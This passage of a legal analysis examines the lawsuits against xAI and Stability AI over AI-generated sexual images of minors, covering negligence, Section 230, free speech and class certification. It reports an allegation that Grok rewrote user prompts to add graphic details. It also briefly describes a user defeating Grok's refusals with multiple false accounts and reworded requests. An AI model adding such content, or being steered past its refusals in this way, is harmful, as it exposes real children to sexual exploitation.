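The plaintiffs measure breach mainly by what other companies do. In the January class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), Berger Montague wrote that OpenAI and Google both filter sexual and abusive content out of the training data for their image and video generators. In March, the Jane Does' lawyers cited Thorn, several child-safety groups and NIST, a US agency that develops technical standards. Thorn's principles are voluntary, and the NIST document, which the lawyers called a standard, is a non-binding survey of techniques.

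Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two coal barges lost in a storm while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. So xAI can't avoid liability for negligence merely by showing that Google's and OpenAI's tools also put people in bikinis in 2025.

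xAI's better defence is that it had safeguards and a determined user beat them. The Next Web reported that the man xAI sued had allegedly opened several accounts under false identities. By xAI's account, Grok refused his requests and he kept rewording them until something worked. This is a fair description of how people defeat filters, but it also shows xAI what a careful company would look for. Refusing the same person again and again without closing the account isn't much of a safeguard. The public accounts of Jane Doe 4's case don't mention any such tricks.

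Stability AI can argue that it should be compared with other developers of open-weight models, not with OpenAI. The plaintiffs can reply that Stability AI's own version 2.0, trained on strictly filtered data in 2022, shows that the company knew how to release a model more carefully.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest point for the plaintiffs to establish. California courts ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not whether it could foresee this stepfather or this app. Stability AI said in 2022 that its filter was meant to limit CSAM, which makes it difficult to argue that it could not foresee CSAM. xAI had written an instruction against CSAM into Grok's published prompts, which suggests that it had also anticipated the risk.

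### Causation when a criminal stands in between

xAI is already blaming users in a London case. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her, and xAI replied that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato says the company has admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If Grok's software did that with requests about the Jane Does, xAI could no longer attribute everything in the pictures to the user.

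In California, a defendant can be liable for negligence even when someone else's crime caused the harm. Courts follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law: if the risk of a crime is what makes conduct negligent, the crime doesn't excuse it. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby door broken in a building with frequent burglaries can still be liable when a burglar gets in. The rule fits the plaintiffs' claim well, since they say xAI was careless because people would use Grok to make CSAM.

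The plaintiffs must also show that the missing safeguard was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. xAI can argue that the stepfather would have used another tool, since nudify apps were easy to find. The allegation that he preferred Grok helps the plaintiffs because it implies that other tools worked less well for him. Even if he had switched, a slower tool might have given him far fewer than 7,000 images to trade.

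The Jane Does need to prove only that better design would probably have prevented the harm, or a meaningful part of it. Berger Montague went further in January, writing that proper data filtering would have prevented the images altogether and making the same claim for red teaming and for prompt filters. It overreached, because no single safeguard is that reliable.

Stability AI can blame both the app's developer and the suspect, but the developer is the bigger problem for the plaintiffs. The developer chose a model, perhaps altered it, and sold the result for a purpose that Stability AI's terms forbade. Under California's component-parts doctrine, a supplier generally isn't liable for a finished product unless the part was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the product. Nobody alleges that Stability AI helped to build this app.

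In *Garcia*, the plaintiff sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew of the dangers, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on her side. Judge Conway also let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Stability AI published its weights for anyone to use, so the plaintiffs will have to rely on the other half of the doctrine and argue that the model was defective when it left the company. In March, the lawyers alleged that Grok had undergone "no substantial change" between its release and its use. They can't safely allege the same about a Stable Diffusion model until they know what the developer did to it.

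The plaintiffs also have to prove that the model was Stability AI's. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills. That approach wouldn't work well here, because the pills were interchangeable, while image models differ in their data and safeguards, and the developer's records could identify the right one.

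### Negligent undertaking, negligence per se and emotional distress

A company that takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. In March the plaintiffs' lawyers said that xAI had done this and that their clients had "reasonably relied" on it. It is hard to see how, since Jane Doe 4, for example, was not relying on xAI's safety team when she posed for a family photo at 11. The parents in DeMarchi's case made a similar argument, that TikTok and YouTube had taken on a duty by offering a way to report videos, according to King & Spalding, a law firm that defended TikTok. That argument failed. The Jane Does would not need to show reliance if xAI's half-hearted efforts increased the danger, but poor safeguards rarely create more danger than having none.

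Under negligence per se, violating a safety law is proof of carelessness. The plaintiffs' lawyers based this claim on the duty to report CSAM, so it can cover only harm that a proper report would have prevented, such as trading that continued while police looked for the stepfather. It does not help the Tennessee plaintiffs if Grok had no part in their images.

In California, negligent infliction of emotional distress is a form of negligence, not a separate tort, so it will probably succeed or fail with the main negligence claim. Intentional infliction is much harder to prove because the conduct must be outrageous and, under *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), the defendant must have aimed it at the plaintiff or known that she was present. xAI did not know of these girls when it released Grok. If its staff knew about the pictures of Jane Doe 4 and let Grok keep making them, she might have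 a claim, but the class would not. Conway dismissed the intentional-distress claim in *Garcia*. Futurism attributed the dismissal to the death of the person who had suffered the distress, which isn't an obstacle here.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as clean water or an unobstructed road. Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told NPR that the claim is about "a scourge on society" and not only her clients. In March the lawyers argued that AI-generated CSAM makes child abuse seem normal, draws some people into offending and corrupts teenagers who make images of classmates. They took these points from a 2025 paper by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff and stated most of them as risks rather than measured effects.

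Courts disagree about whether this old doctrine covers the sale of lawful products:

- On opioids, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against such claims in 2024. But in 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for a public nuisance there.
- On vaping, another San Francisco federal judge allowed nuisance claims against the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2020. Juul settled with most of the plaintiffs.
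- On social media, Gonzalez Rogers let school districts pursue nuisance claims in 2024, a few months after Kuhl had dismissed similar suits.

California is one of the better places to bring the public nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew of the danger. Making and selling the paint wasn't enough for liability. The plaintiffs can point to xAI's advertising of spicy mode, but xAI promoted adult nudity, and they would need to show it knew this would lead to CSAM. As far as is publicly known, Stability AI didn't advertise its models for sexual images.

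Most of the successful public nuisance plaintiffs were governments. A private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it was specially injurious to her. The Jane Does should meet that condition, since the images show them. It is harder to answer the objection that each altered photo violates one girl's privacy, so even thousands of them may be private wrongs rather than a public nuisance.

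### The right of publicity and unfair competition

California's section 3344 lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness in a product or in advertising without consent. A parent must consent for a minor. The minimum award is $750. In March the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that xAI had used the girls' likenesses to sell Grok subscriptions, but they identified no advertisement that showed any of the girls. They could argue instead that each picture was itself the product, but they would still have to show that xAI used the likenesses knowingly. Artists brought a publicity claim against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and in October 2023 a judge largely granted the company's motion to dismiss their suit but allowed them to amend it, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

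The unfair-competition claim looks even weaker. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but for this claim the lawyers listed only distress, harassment, loss of privacy and a risk of further harm. The law allows injunctions and the return of money but not damages, and the plaintiffs never paid xAI anything for these images.

State governments don't face those limits. Oregon claims that releasing Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). If a court accepts that, the finding would help the Jane Does, though they may be unable to bring the same claim themselves.

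### Which state's law applies

In March the lawyers relied on California law for everyone. A federal court in California uses that state's three-step method for choosing between laws. The judge asks whether the laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own, and finally which state's interest would suffer more if its law were not applied.

The laws do differ, as this outline shows:

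| | Design defect | Damages for distress |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two tests, and the company must justify the design once the plaintiff shows causation | No general cap, but each negligent defendant pays only its own share |
| Tennessee | The plaintiff proves the defect, and a "product" is a tangible object or goods | Usually capped at $750,000 for each plaintiff |
| Wisconsin | The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed | No general cap |
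| Wyoming | The plaintiff proves that the product was unreasonably dangerous | The state constitution forbids caps, but each defendant pays only its own share |

Tennessee law defines a product as something tangible, which could end the strict-liability claim against Stability AI because model weights are not obviously tangible. The three Tennessee plaintiffs therefore have the most to gain from California law, but they also have the weakest grounds for invoking it against Stability AI, which is headquartered in London. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 fits a general image generator poorly, because it covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness without permission, such as a nudify app.

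For Jane Doe 4, the rule that divides damages by share of fault may matter most. Suppose a jury valued her distress at $1 million and put 80% of the blame on her stepfather. On the negligence claim, xAI would owe $200,000 under either Wyoming or California law, and she would have to seek the rest from his estate. Wisconsin law would require Jane Doe 5 to prove that a safer design was available, while California law would leave xAI to argue that one wasn't. The evidence on alternative designs for Grok is good enough that this difference might not change the result.

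The plaintiffs' case for California law is stronger against xAI, which was based in Palo Alto when they sued and presumably made many of its decisions about Grok there. xAI can reply that the girls were injured where they live. The servers may also have been outside California. In March the lawyers said much of the production took place in Northern California, but xAI has large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and it isn't publicly known which machines handled these photos.

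Texas is a less likely candidate. xAI tried to move the related class action there under X's terms of service (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*), but the judge refused (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). One plaintiff in that suit accuses her father of altering her childhood photos with Grok, and nobody alleges that she used X. A relative of hers, like one of Jane Doe 4's, may have agreed to the company's terms, but that wouldn't normally bind either plaintiff.

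If the judge applies the law of each plaintiff's home state, a nationwide class could involve the tort law of 50 states. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit overturned a nationwide class of car buyers because it found that California's consumer laws couldn't govern purchases made in other states. If the nationwide class fails, the lawyers could still pursue the Tennessee subclasses, but there are no subclasses for Wyoming or Wisconsin.

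## Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the companies

Even if the plaintiffs can prove every element of a claim, the companies may have a defence. Section 230 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, and the First Amendment protects speech. News outlets have not reported that either company has moved to dismiss the amended complaint, so this section describes defences they could raise. xAI has already made some of the speech arguments in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification.

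Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when online services mostly carried words and pictures that their users had made, but Grok generates new ones. The day after the March filing, Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the suit could test the law's boundaries.

### The three-part test

The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230 protects a company if

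1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service,
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and
3. that information came from "another information content provider".

xAI easily meets the first condition, because millions of people connect to its servers. The second depends on the claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit told judges to look at the duty behind each claim and ask whether it comes from the company's role as a publisher, and whether meeting it would force the company to monitor what others post. Sending an image to a user looks something like publishing. Producing the image doesn't, since a publisher chooses and issues material that someone else has made.

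Most of the dispute will be about the third condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a picture can have two creators. If xAI is one of them, it loses the protection for that picture, no matter how much the user is to blame.

### The user's image or xAI's

The Ninth Circuit treats a company as partly responsible for content if the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that Section 230 did not protect those features, because the site had helped to create the alleged discrimination,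 but that it did protect the blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

xAI would argue that Grok is closer to the blank box. The stepfather allegedly chose the child, uploaded the photo and asked for sexual images, and Grok would have put a hat on her just as readily. The *Roommates* court said that a search engine doesn't become responsible for discrimination when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate". In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), it had also protected a dating site after someone made a fake profile of an actress, even though the site's own questions and menus had shaped the profile.

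In its Minnesota complaint, xAI called Grok Imagine's output "images and videos that users create", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). When xAI sued a user in July, it asked the court to make him cover the company's costs from his alleged victims' lawsuits, Techdirt reported.

But *Roommates* also gives an example that fits the plaintiffs' case better than the search engine fits xAI's. A website can correct a user's spelling and keep its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork", because the edit makes the message defamatory. Similarly, Jane Doe 4's photo was an ordinary family picture until Grok allegedly altered it.

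xAI can answer that the careless editor acted on its own initiative, whereas Grok did what the user asked. That is a real difference, but a request for a picture isn't a picture. The stepfather supplied a clothed child and some words. The model supplied the body, the pose and the realistic detail, and those are the parts that make the image CSAM. Someone who asks a painter for an illegal painting shares responsibility for it without becoming its only creator.

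In March, Lieff Cabraser made a weaker version of this argument, writing that a generated image "could not have existed but for the model". That is true but not enough, because a defamatory post on a message board couldn't have existed there without the board, and Section 230 still protects the board. The plaintiffs should focus on where the unlawful part of the image came from. Their case would be even stronger if Grok had added graphic details to the stepfather's prompts, as Jess Asato alleges it did to other users' prompts in the London case.

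A man using Grok privately also may not have "provided" anything in the sense Congress meant. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit said that the original author must have handed over the material in circumstances suggesting that it was for publication online. The stepfather, by contrast, gave xAI a photo to get a different picture back. This helps the plaintiffs, but courts have also applied Section 230 to private messages, so the argument probably won't win the case on its own.

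Judges have said little about generative AI and Section 230. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content, and so falls outside the statute. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI creates. Courts don't have to follow a justice's remarks during argument or a legislator's later opinion of a law.

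The best-known recent ruling on a chatbot's output, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), doesn't settle the matter either, because the company's motion to dismiss did not rely on Section 230. Its lawyers may have doubted the defence would work, but they could also have had tactical reasons for leaving it out.

*Forrest v. Meta* (2024), from the same federal district, is closer. An Australian businessman sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit because the parties disputed whether Meta's advertising software was a neutral tool or had contributed to their content. Pitts is also handling the separate class action over Grok deepfakes that KQED described, so he may have to apply the same reasoning to Grok's images.

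The plaintiffs have the better argument on the third condition, at least for images that Grok made on xAI's servers. But the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on a generated image, and a judge who sees Grok as an unusually powerful editing program could reasonably disagree.

### How the Ninth Circuit treats claims about design

The plaintiffs' fallback is that they are suing over how xAI designed Grok. That can avoid Section 230 even where other people's content played some part in the harm. The Ninth Circuit's rulings show how narrow the opening is:

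| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | Outcome under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) | A Snapchat filter that showed how fast the user was moving | Design claim could proceed |
| *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) | An anonymous messaging app and its broken promise to unmask bullies | Design claims failed, misrepresentation claims could proceed |
| *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) | A dating app that matched a 15-year-old boy with adult men | Design claims failed |
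| *Doe v. Twitter* (2025) | Slow removal of CSAM, a poor reporting tool and failure to report promptly to NCMEC | Removal claims failed, both reporting claims could proceed |

In *Lemmon*, three young men died in a crash after one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles an hour. Many users believed the app rewarded high speeds. The court held that Snap's alleged duty was to make a reasonably safe product, and that Snap could have met that duty without checking anything its users posted. The parents didn't need to show that any message had caused the crash.

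Grindr and Yolo fared better in court because the harm in their cases came from messages between users. The plaintiffs argued that the apps were badly designed, but the remedy they wanted would have required the companies to control those messages.

The Jane Does' claims fall between these cases. The plaintiffs object to images, which are content, but they also say that Grok itself has a dangerous ability. Which safeguards they focus on could therefore matter. Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data, or switching off edits that undress people, changes what Grok can do for every user. Watching accounts for suspicious requests is much closer to ordinary content moderation. If the judge decides that the images are the users' content, the plaintiffs would do better to rely on the training data and the editing feature.

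xAI may have helped them on this. In Minnesota it described the ability at issue as an "image-editing feature" that it could turn off selectively, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. That makes it harder for the company to claim that it could protect people only by reviewing every picture.

### *Doe v. Twitter* and the report about Jane Doe 4

*Doe v. Twitter* is the most relevant ruling for Jane Doe 4, because the Ninth Circuit separated claims about moderating CSAM from claims about reporting it. Someone had pressured the plaintiffs, two boys, into sending sexual images when they were 13. Twitter users later posted the material. One boy and his mother complained, but Twitter replied that it found no violation of its rules. It removed the posts nine days after the first complaint, when a federal agent intervened.

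The court held that Section 230 barred claims that Twitter should have removed the posts sooner or stopped its software from spreading them. It let two others proceed:

- Once Twitter actually knew of the CSAM, federal law required it to tell NCMEC. It could do that without removing or editing a post, so the duty did not treat it as a publisher.
- Twitter had allegedly designed its tools in a way that made CSAM hard to report. The court treated this as a claim about a product, separate from Twitter's decisions about what to publish.

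Section 230 won't protect xAI if the judge finds that Grok created the images, so Jane Doe 4 won't need this ruling. If the judge instead attributes the images to the stepfather, the ruling could allow part of her case to continue.

The clearest parallel to the Twitter case would be a claim over images that xAI knew about before February 2026 and didn't report. Section 230 should not block that claim, but actual knowledge would be harder for her to show than it was for the boys, because Twitter's staff had looked at the posts and answered a complaint.

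Her complaint about the missing IP address also seems to fall outside Section 230, since a company can fill in a form without publishing or removing anything. The same goes for answering a subpoena, if investigators sent one. But the Twitter ruling only removes an obstacle for her and doesn't add to what the law requires in a report.

The ruling on reporting tools doesn't help her much. She didn't know about the images while her stepfather was allegedly making them, so a better reporting tool wouldn't have stopped him. Google and TikTok have also urged judges to read this part of the decision narrowly. In the case about how they handled reports of dangerous videos, they argued that it doesn't protect every claim about "reporting tools" from dismissal, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025).

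Seeking more than the Ninth Circuit gave them, the *Twitter* plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to take the case, according to the docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026).

### What winning or losing on Section 230 would mean

If Section 230 covers Grok's images, it would probably defeat the Masha's Law claims and most of the state-law claims. Section 230 has an exception for enforcing federal criminal law, including the child-pornography chapter. But in *M.H. v. Omegle* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit held that the exception doesn't extend to a victim's civil suit under Masha's Law. The separate exception for trafficking suits would still be available, subject to the strict knowledge requirement from *Does v. Reddit*.

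If xAI loses on Section 230 at the start, it may have to wait until the case ends to appeal. Meta tried to appeal immediately after a judge rejected part of its Section 230 defence in the social-media cases. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals in August because it did not yet have jurisdiction. xAI could ask for special permission to appeal sooner, but it would have no automatic right to do so. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs could use discovery to get Grok's logs and xAI's internal messages, which may help them more than an early legal victory.

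### Can Stability AI use Section 230 at all?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect Stability AI if the Tennessee app's developer ran a downloaded model. An "interactive computer service" must provide or enable access by multiple users to a computer server, and a copy of Stable Diffusion running on someone's laptop doesn't do that.

Stability AI's best response is that the statute also covers some software makers, including those whose tools filter, organise or display content. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied it to an antivirus software company, but the court relied on the fact that customers connected to the company's servers for updates. Stability AI would need to show a similar connection for the version of its model in the app. Putting the model on a public download site might count as running or using an online service, but the plaintiffs are not suing over people's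 ability to connect to that site.

The third condition is even harder for Stability AI to satisfy. The plaintiffs say it chose the training pictures, loosened a filter and released the model. Those were its own decisions, and the weights were its own product. Stability AI could correctly argue that the Tennessee images were other people's content, but the plaintiffs don't accuse it of publishing them.

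The more successfully Stability AI argues that it had no contact with the photos or the finished images, the less it resembles the services that Section 230 protects. Its arguments about duty and causation are much better defences. If the app sent the girls' photos to Stability AI's paid servers, the company would easily meet Section 230's first condition, but it would then face the same argument as xAI over who created the images.

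### Morphed images and *Free Speech Coalition*

The First Amendment gives neither company a general right to make or distribute CSAM. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that sexual pictures of real children have no constitutional protection, largely because making them involves abusing a child. AI complicates that reasoning because software can make such a picture without a child posing for it.

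The companies would start with *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned pictures that appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, including wholly computer-made images and films with young-looking adult actors. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it applied even when no real child was involved. The Court held that the government could not prohibit that much lawful speech just because the speech might encourage some people to commit crimes or make prosecutions harder.

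But the justices did not decide whether the rule on morphed images was valid, because nobody in the case had challenged it. They added that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to those in *Ferber*. The harm comes from placing a recognisable child in a sexual scene, even if the scene never happened.

Appeals courts have since rejected free-speech defences in several cases over morphed images:

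- *United States v. Bach* (2005): the Eighth Circuit found no protection for a picture that combined a known boy's face with another boy's nude body.
- *United States v. Hotaling* (2011): the Second Circuit reached the same result for girls' faces on the bodies of adult women.
- *Doe v. Boland* (2012): the Sixth Circuit applied the principle in the civil case over Dean Boland's courtroom exhibits.
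- *United States v. Mecham* (2020): the Fifth Circuit joined them in a case about a grandfather who had used pictures of his grandchildren.

The Eighth Circuit reasoned slightly differently in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), which involved an image of a girl's face on an adult body. The judges doubted that the image fell into the unprotected category, since no child had been abused to make it. This was the reading of the law most favourable to the man who made the image, but they still upheld his conviction because the government had a compelling reason to protect the girl and no less restrictive way to do it.

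None of these decisions binds a court in California, but together they make the constitutional objection to liability for the images themselves very weak. The proposed classes cover only altered photos of real people, so the judge doesn't have to decide the harder question of wholly synthetic images. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin threw out a possession charge against a man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make such images at home. That ruling rested on a person's right to possess obscene material privately, so it doesn't help a company that allegedly made morphed images and sent them to someone else.

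xAI has a more serious argument about knowledge. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court said that a bookseller couldn't be punished for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. Otherwise shops would stop selling books they hadn't inspected, including lawful ones. xAI could say the same about strict liability for defective design, since a company that had to pay for every mistaken image of a child might ban lawful pictures of adults too.

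*Smith* is an imperfect comparison because it was a criminal case and the bookseller hadn't written the book, but it still gives a judge a reason to prefer the negligence claim to strict liability. A court order banning all sexual images would raise the same concern, since *Free Speech Coalition* is a strong precedent against suppressing lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech. An order to stop sexualizing uploaded photos of children would be much easier to defend.

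### Is releasing model weights a form of speech?

Stability AI would need a different First Amendment argument because it is being sued over a model. Courts have often treated code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but held that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

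It is harder to argue that the First Amendment protects an AI model's weights than that it protects source code, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads a program. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and people can communicate through material that needs a machine to interpret it. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is protected expression.

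More recent cases tend to focus on function. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited a 2026 ruling in which the Third Circuit treated code for 3D-printed guns as unexpressive, and a 2024 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on tools for breaking digital locks. The state was arguing about Grok, but the reasoning applies at least as well to downloaded weights, because the Jane Does object to Stable Diffusion's ability to produce an image rather than to any idea it expresses.

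If the judge does treat the weights as speech, Stability AI still wouldn't be immune, but the plaintiffs might have to show more than carelessness. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Nobody has shown that Stability AI intended criminals to use its models, and most people who download them have lawful uses in mind. If the court required proof of intent, the case against Stability AI would probably end.

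That outcome seems unlikely, because a judge could accept that releasing weights has some expressive value and still apply ordinary negligence law to the way the model works.

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota nudification ban

The Minnesota case shows most clearly which speech arguments xAI is willing to make. The state's law bars companies from letting people use a tool that realistically adds an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person when the original didn't show it. The law covers images of adults as well as children, and a company can owe $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect.

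xAI argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content, and so must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. It complained that the law makes no exception for consent, art, medicine or politics. Its examples included an AI picture of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The company calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 unlawful images could owe $50 billion. It said existing laws against sharing such images would restrict less speech, and objected that a company could be liable without knowing about the image.

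Minnesota answered that Grok Imagine is a tool and that xAI isn't speaking when a customer uses it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also argued that xAI couldn't represent its users, because its own rules forbid them to make such images. The state defended the law's breadth by saying that it exempts obvious parody, since it covers only images that look real, and that people can still edit photos by hand. The state preferred to stop the images at their source because laws against sharing them help only after the victim has lost her privacy.

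Minnesota's description of Grok as a tool that users control creates a problem for the Jane Does, who need the judge in California to see it as more than that. If the pictures are users' speech made with xAI's tool, they look more like information provided by someone else, which is what xAI needs under Section 230. Minnesota cited the Jane Does' lawsuit in support of its ban, although it mistakenly described all five plaintiffs as children whose photos had been run through Grok Imagine.

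xAI, for its part, relied on its users' rights and avoided claiming the images as its own expression. That lets it tell the same story in both courts. It may also explain why AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories for the suit. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so it was an obvious extra argument. But raising it would have invited a ruling on who creates Grok's images, and a loss on that could have hurt xAI in every damages case. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' rights, though she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

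Some civil-liberties advocates share xAI's concerns about the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that the law could cover a person who edits a photo of themselves, and that legislators had ignored the state Supreme Court's guidance on how to write such a law. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version but opposed the final one. The US Justice Department also largely backed xAI's speech arguments, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

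Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted him as writing that if xAI had genuinely feared irreparable harm, it "would have acted more quickly". He also found that any damage to xAI's business could be addressed in the final ruling, and that the public interest favoured the state. According to AI Challenge Watch, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, so his decision is of little use to the Jane Does on that question.

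xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was a single sentence with no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider the chances of success before granting such a request, so the order is a modestly good sign for xAI's challenge.

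The Minnesota case is a much weaker sign of how the defence will fare in California. xAI is challenging the Minnesota law because it might also forbid other material, including satire and images made with adults' consent. The Eighth Circuit could strike down the whole law for that reason, and xAI could still be liable for a morphed image of an 11-year-old.

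## Class status, remedies and what courts have decided so far

The five plaintiffs need a judge's permission, called certification, to sue on behalf of anyone else, even if their own claims survive the companies' defences. There is no public report that a judge has certified either of the two proposed nationwide classes. Plaintiffs usually ask for certification after months of discovery, because they need the defendant's records to show how much the victims' claims have in common.

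### What a judge must find

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a class action to have a large enough class, common questions, typical claims, and named plaintiffs and lawyers who can represent everyone fairly. If the class seeks damages, Rule 23(b)(3) also requires that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action be better than the alternatives.

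Plaintiffs need more than a shared grievance to be certified as a class. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs sought to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees, alleging discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court rejected the class because local managers had made most of the decisions, so there was no single explanation for why each woman had lost out. The Jane Does are better placed because one company, xAI, decided what safeguards Grok had.

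The class against xAI should be large enough for certification. Courts often treat about 40 members as enough, and Lieff Cabraser alleges thousands. The Tennessee subclass against Stability AI could have more difficulty meeting the size requirement. The only group of Tennessee victims described publicly is Jane Doe 1 and the 18 or more other girls on the Discord server, though the lawyers may know of others.

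Jane Doe 4 may not be the best representative, although her story is the most striking. In *Hanon v. Dataproducts* (1992), the Ninth Circuit said that a named plaintiff may be unsuitable if she would be preoccupied with a defence unique to her. xAI will argue that Jane Doe 4 can't use Masha's Law because she was an adult when her stepfather allegedly altered her photo. Jane Doe 5 seems to avoid that problem, so she could represent people who were still minors when their photos were altered, and Jane Doe 4 could represent those who had grown up by then.

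### The same safeguards, but different images and offenders

In March, Lieff Cabraser listed ten questions that it said were common to the class. They ask what xAI knew about Grok's output, whether it promoted and profited from Grok anyway, whether it owed the victims a duty of care, and whether it could have added safeguards. The same documents and witnesses could answer most of these for everyone. But none of the ten asks whether a particular image is CSAM, whether a missing safeguard caused it, or how much it hurt the person shown. The companies will concentrate on those issues:

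| Issue | Class against xAI | Class against Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safeguards | Mostly common, though xAI tightened them in January 2026 | Common only within each model version |
| Which model made the image | xAI's logs could show it | Depends on each app developer's records |
| Whether the image is CSAM | Individual | Individual |
| Whether better safeguards would have prevented it | Partly individual, because users asked in different ways | Largely individual, because developers may have altered the model |
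| Distress | Individual | Individual |

The judge could deal with the January change by dividing the xAI class by date. The Stability AI class seems harder to fix, because every app adds another developer, another set of changes to the model and perhaps another version of Stable Diffusion. That class looks more like the one in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), where the Supreme Court rejected a settlement covering people exposed to different asbestos products for different lengths of time.

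Certification of the Masha's Law claims may depend on how the court reads "knowingly," which is also central to the merits. If it is enough that xAI knew people were using Grok to make CSAM, one trial could settle the point for the whole class. If xAI had to know about the particular image, the claims could fail on the merits, and the court would have to determine who at the company saw which images of each victim, which could also defeat certification.

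The best precedents for the plaintiffs come from suits against MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub. In 2023, federal judges in California and Alabama each certified a class of people who had appeared as minors in sexual videos or images on its sites. Those victims also had different abusers and different injuries, but their claims centred on policies that the company applied to everyone. xAI can answer that almost anything on a pornography site is sexually explicit, whereas a court would have to decide which of Grok's images meet the federal definition.

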